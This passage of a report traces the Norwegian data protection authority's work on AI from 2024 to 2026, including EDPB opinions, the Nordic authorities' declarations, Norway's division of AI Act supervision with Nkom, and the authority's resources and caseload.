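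In the autumn of 2025, LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, announced that from 3 November it would use European members' profiles and public posts to train generative AI. It too relied on legitimate interest, and it gave members a setting to opt out. The first two steps of the test raise much the same questions as for Meta. In the balancing test, LinkedIn can point out that people write their profiles for strangers to read. But they do so to find work or customers, so they cannot easily hide their profiles to protect themselves. An opt-out that is easy to find and requires no reasons is therefore especially important on LinkedIn. Datatilsynet opened its own LinkedIn account in 2024, the year it left X.

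In her foreword to Datatilsynet's annual report for 2025, the director again mentions guides for individuals, this time on privacy on various platforms. As in 2024, the authority's direct help to users is easier to document than its influence on the companies.

### Later guidance from the Board

Opinion 28/2024 was meant to be part of a larger body of guidance. The Board's work programme for 2024 and 2025 included guidelines on anonymisation, pseudonymisation and data scraping for generative AI. In January 2025, the Board issued draft guidelines on pseudonymisation, which replaces direct identifiers such as names with codes. The planned guidelines on scraping matter more to AI developers, because the opinion describes possible safeguards but does not specify which would be enough.

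In January 2026 the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted Joint Opinion 1/2026 on the European Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act. The Commission wanted to let more companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, a subject that the Board's members had also added to Opinion 28/2024 at the last minute. The two bodies accepted the aim but wanted to keep the condition that such processing be strictly necessary. They also opposed removing a duty to register certain AI systems that their providers consider not to be high-risk, and asked for a clear role for data protection authorities in AI sandboxes.

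The request about sandboxes relates to work Datatilsynet has already begun. Datatilsynet reports that the ministry has asked it to set up a sandbox under the AI Act with Norway's communications authority and digitalisation directorate. Norway would therefore have had reason to support that part of the joint opinion, but the text presents the collective view of the Board and does not give the positions of the EEA members.

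## Nordic declarations on AI, 2022 to 2026

Norway's position is easier to identify in the Nordic cooperation than on the Board, because the head of each authority signs the group's declarations by name. The data protection authorities of Denmark, the Faroe Islands, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Sweden and Åland have held a yearly Nordic Meeting since 1988 to discuss current problems and compare their practice. In recent years they have ended it with a short declaration named after the host city, so names can repeat. DataGuidance's *International* reports on a Stockholm Declaration from May 2019, seven years before the one that deals with the AI Act.

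The declarations impose no duties on companies, and an authority that ignores one faces no sanction. They mostly record what the authorities discussed and plan to do together, and they give the group a common position to present to the Nordic governments. The meeting also gives Datatilsynet regular contact with the Danish, Finnish and Swedish authorities, which can vote on the Board. Anu Talus, who signed for Finland in Oslo in 2024, was then also the Board's chair.

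### Helsinki and Reykjavík, 2022 and 2023

AI came into the declarations indirectly, through the EU's "digital package", a group of new laws on online platforms, data and AI. In Helsinki in 2022, the Nordic data protection authorities recognised that these laws overlap with the GDPR. They wanted to avoid fragmented supervision and ensure consistent enforcement, as they recalled in the *Oslo Declaration* (2024). For example, a company that uses AI to sort job applications processes personal data and may also have to meet the AI Act's requirements. Two regulators could then examine the same system and reach different conclusions.

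The Nordic Data Protection Authorities' *Reykjavík Declaration* (2023) does not mention AI. The authorities met on 15 and 16 May 2023, about six weeks after Italy restricted ChatGPT and a month after the Board set up its taskforce. They referred to the digital package only as a reason to work more efficiently, because they all already had heavy workloads.

They did, however, agree on arrangements they could have used for AI. The heads would meet remotely every quarter and pool resources for guidance and for investigations started on their own initiative. The authorities also decided to set up a forum for analysis and foresight, and to explore relying more on risk and data when choosing audit subjects. OpenAI had no European lead authority at that point, so the Nordic authorities could have coordinated investigations of ChatGPT among themselves, but there is no evidence that they did.

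### Oslo, 2024

Datatilsynet hosted the meeting on 30 and 31 May 2024. The Council of the EU had given the AI Act its final approval on 21 May, according to the legal database Europalov, and the ChatGPT taskforce had published its report on 24 May. AI was now one of the declaration's four subjects, alongside children's rights, the digital package and fines.

The authorities wrote that the AI Act does not replace the GDPR, and that both must be applied because most development, training and use of AI involves personal data. The AI Act sets requirements mainly according to how risky a use is, while the GDPR applies whenever an organisation processes personal data. The maker of an image filter, for instance, has no specific duties under the AI Act but still needs a legal basis for collecting photographs of people.

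The authorities asked the Nordic governments to assess their resource needs carefully. With enough resources, they could give practical guidance on AI and reduce the harm from legal uncertainty. They also expected to have tasks under the AI Act itself and named three possible roles:

- They could take part in regulatory sandboxes, like the one Datatilsynet already ran.
- They could be market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems on the market and can demand changes.
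- They could act more generally as authorities protecting fundamental rights.

The authorities tied their request for more funding to specific new work. They noted that limited resources already affected how quickly and effectively they could respond to violations, and they considered the situation in Åland especially difficult.

In the declaration, the Nordic authorities also ask governments to review whether national law supports responsible development, training and use of AI, and in particular whether it provides a legal basis for using personal data. This matters most for public bodies. Companies can try to rely on legitimate interest, as Meta did, but the GDPR does not allow public authorities to do so when performing their tasks. They usually need support in national law, and a statute that lets a hospital use patient records for treatment does not necessarily let it train a model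 on them. A clear statute could allow a project that would otherwise be legally doubtful, so the Nordic authorities were not simply asking for stricter rules.

Two later legislative proposals fit this request, though neither is known to have resulted from the Oslo Declaration. In September 2026, Denmark's Agency for Digital Government began a consultation on a bill about public bodies' development and use of AI systems that process personal data (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse*, 2026). Norway's Ministry of Justice proposed rules on using police and border data to test and develop information systems. Datatilsynet supported having such rules but wanted as much openness as possible towards the people concerned and sufficient controls, especially for data collected by covert methods. It also found it unclear whether the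 general data protection act or the police register act would apply.

### The Board's Statement 3/2024

In July 2024, about six weeks after the Oslo meeting, the Board adopted Statement 3/2024 on the role of data protection authorities under the AI Act. It was more specific than the Nordic authorities had been, recommending that data protection authorities become the market surveillance authorities for high-risk AI in law enforcement, border management, the administration of justice and democratic processes. The AI Act already requires the supervisor in these areas to be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence, so the Board was mainly asking states to choose the data protection authority.

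The Board also asked states to consider having data protection authorities supervise other high-risk systems likely to affect people's rights over their data. In its view, data protection authorities that take on market surveillance should also be the single point of contact for the public and for other countries' regulators. The Nordic authorities had named market surveillance only as one possible task and had not asked to coordinate the work.

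Both texts call for adequate resources. The Nordic text also asks for a legal basis in national law, which is not among the Board's main recommendations. The two texts appeared so close together that their similarities do not show Nordic influence on the Board. The authorities had a common interest in a strong role and were probably preparing their arguments at the same time. The European Commission's AI Office later wrote to the Board about the statement, and the Board replied on 28 November 2024, according to the EDPB's *Artificial intelligence* page.

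### Tórshavn and Stockholm, 2025 and 2026

The authorities met in Tórshavn in the Faroe Islands on 21 and 22 May 2025. On AI they focused on law enforcement, agreeing to exchange knowledge and experience so that the police use personal data lawfully and effectively. According to the account of the declaration in Ísland.is' *Nordic Data Protection Authority meeting in Thórshöfn* (2025), they wanted to strengthen this cooperation because law enforcement authorities are constantly introducing new solutions. The discussion was more specific than in Oslo, where the authorities had covered AI in general terms, but they agreed only to share what they knew and did not set common limits on, for example, facial recognition.

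The authorities also exchanged experiences with sandboxes and repeated that they need clear powers and resources for the digital package. By then the Nordic countries were at different stages in introducing the EU's new laws, which made it harder for the authorities to work on them together. Much of the declaration concerns everyday work, such as handling large numbers of complaints and assessing security breaches by common criteria.

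There was some progress on one earlier request. In Oslo, the authorities had regretted that their counterparts in Finland, Åland and the Faroe Islands could not fine public bodies, as the others could. The Tórshavn text refers to changes in Finland intended to extend fines to the public sector, and the authorities said they would welcome the same in Åland and the Faroe Islands. This could eventually matter for AI too, since public bodies use a lot of sensitive data.

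At the meeting in Stockholm on 21 and 22 May 2026, the authorities acknowledged that they need to cooperate more with other regulators, because many rules on data protection and digitalisation overlap. Ísland.is' *Stockholm Declaration signed* (2026) gives as examples the AI Act and the Data Act, an EU law on data access and sharing. The authorities also discussed the geopolitical situation and a balanced and "even more pragmatic approach" to their tasks.

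About 50 people attended, according to GRIP's *Nordic DPAs' Stockholm Declaration marks greater alignment on AI and GDPR enforcement*. The Icelandic summary does not fully support that headline, since it contains no plan for joint enforcement. The emphasis had still changed since Oslo in 2024, when the authorities were setting out which tasks they might have under the AI Act. By 2026 they were preparing to share oversight of AI with other regulators, and the Norwegian government had already decided on such a division.

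### How Norway divided the work

In March 2025 the Norwegian government presented a plan for administering the AI Act. It chose Nkom, the communications authority, to coordinate supervision. The AI sandbox was to be part of KI Norge, the government's national arena for AI, with Datatilsynet as one of the partners.

Datatilsynet expects to have a central role together with Nkom, the digitalisation directorate Digdir and "other market surveillance authorities". In 2025 Datatilsynet, Nkom and Digdir signed a cooperation agreement, started to define who should give guidance on what, and drew up a plan for setting up the sandbox. Datatilsynet got a place in the system, as the Oslo Declaration had called for, but it did not get the coordinating role. If Nkom also becomes the point of contact, the arrangement will depart from the Board's advice.

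The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance describes the three agencies' cooperation in its August 2026 report to the Storting, *Datatilsynets og Personvernnemndas årsrapportar for 2025* (2026), but does not explain why the government preferred Nkom. Part of the reason may be that much of the AI Act resembles product safety law, with requirements for testing and documentation, and Nkom already checks that radio equipment on the Norwegian market complies with the rules. Datatilsynet was also short of capacity. But it had years of experience with AI projects in its sandbox, and the most serious risks of many AI systems concern the people whose data they process. The choice of Nkom is therefore defensible only if Datatilsynet has the time to take part properly.

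For now the question is partly theoretical, because the AI Act does not yet apply in Norway. The government held a consultation on a draft law in the summer of 2025 and planned for it to take effect in late summer 2026. It then postponed the bill, and digitalisation minister Karianne Tung now aims to present it in spring 2027, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). The timing depends partly on negotiations with the EU over adaptations and on adding the act to the EEA Agreement. Norway must also make an Article 103 reservation, according to the government's EEA note on Europalov, so a decision to add the act will bind Norway only after the country has completed its constitutional procedures, normally by obtaining the Storting's consent.

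Meanwhile, the EU's amendments to the act, on which the Board had commented in January, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Teige's *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* (2026) reports that Norway's government opened a consultation on the amendments on 30 October. By then Torgeir Micaelsen had taken over as minister.

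Since 2 August 2026, organisations in the EU have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes. Because of the delay, these duties do not apply in Norway, but Norwegian companies must follow them for systems that are to be used in the EU. Funderud (2026) writes in *Nye KI-regler* that California has banned employers from using AI to interpret employees' emotions, and that a similar ban, with exceptions, was still pending in Norway in October.

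Tung stressed that existing law, including data protection law, still applies to the development and use of AI. In Oslo, the authorities had argued that both the AI Act and the GDPR were necessary. More than two years later, Norway has only the GDPR, which leaves Datatilsynet with more of the responsibility for AI than the authorities envisaged in the Oslo Declaration.

### More complaints, little more money

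The government did not meet the request for resources in 2025 with any large increase, as figures from Datatilsynet show:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation, million kroner | 83.9 | 87.0 |
| Full-time equivalents | 56.5 | 57.2 |
| New cases | 4,736 | 5,532 |
| Complaints from individuals | 902 | 1,848 |
| Decisions on corrective measures or fines | 44 | 36 |

The allocation rose by 3.7 per cent, while complaints from individuals rose by 105 per cent. About 2 million of the 87 million kroner was compensation for that year's wage settlement, so Datatilsynet had little new money. The ministry's breakdown includes 6 million for Datatilsynet's existing sandbox and 1.5 million for work on children's digital lives, but no separate sum for preparing for the AI Act.

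AI accounts for part of the extra work. Datatilsynet received 4 complaints written wholly or partly with AI in May 2024 and 54 in May 2025. Such complaints often cite irrelevant or nonexistent laws, and it can be hard to work out what happened. They cannot explain the whole increase. The ministry also points to a digital complaint form introduced in spring 2024, which probably made it easier to complain, and notes that complaints are rising across Europe.

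The pressure has affected enforcement. Datatilsynet issued two fines in 2025, down from five the year before. It tried to avoid sanctions where possible because they take more work, and in 132 decisions it found a breach without imposing any sanction or corrective measure. Datatilsynet warns that it already has to give lower priority to inspections and targeted guidance, and that a lack of resources could in the worst case put it in breach of the GDPR.

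The figures call for some caution. Datatilsynet had 6.6 million kroner left at the end of 2025, which seems odd for an authority short of money. It attributes this to an unexpected fall in its pension premium, and it also had long vacancies during the year. A one-off saving like this does not pay for permanent staff. The number of complaints is also an imperfect measure of workload, since some are simple and Datatilsynet has introduced templates and a faster track for them.

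The closest thing to the assessment requested in Oslo is an evaluation of Datatilsynet by DFØ, the government's agency for public and financial management, which the ministry commissioned in 2023, before the Oslo meeting. Datatilsynet writes that the evaluators stressed the need to strengthen the authority as well as to make it more efficient, while the ministry highlights good work within the existing budget and the advice to use resources wisely. The ministry expresses understanding for the strain, promises to monitor the authority's resources, and asks it to continue working more efficiently. It also accepts that new EU laws could together increase the authority's work considerably, which was the problem raised in Oslo, but it does not commit to funding a solution.

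### Joint work beyond the declarations

At the Oslo meeting, the seven authorities adopted common principles on how game developers should safeguard children's rights in online games. This is their clearest joint product, and although it is not about AI, it shows that they can agree on guidance for a particular industry.

Nordic cooperation on AI has mainly consisted of exchanges. The sandbox team from Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, visited Datatilsynet in 2025 to share experience and discuss plans and further cooperation. Datatilsynet also had exchanges outside the Nordic countries. That year it presented its own sandbox and the planned AI sandbox to Croatia's data protection authority and to Latvian officials, and it takes part in a European subgroup on AI sandboxes.

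The Nordic authorities do not appear to have issued joint guidance on AI or jointly investigated an AI company. One reason may be that the Irish authority is the lead authority for Meta, LinkedIn and now OpenAI. Joint guidance for Nordic schools, hospitals or police forces would be easier, since each authority supervises these bodies itself, though differences in national law would limit its detail.
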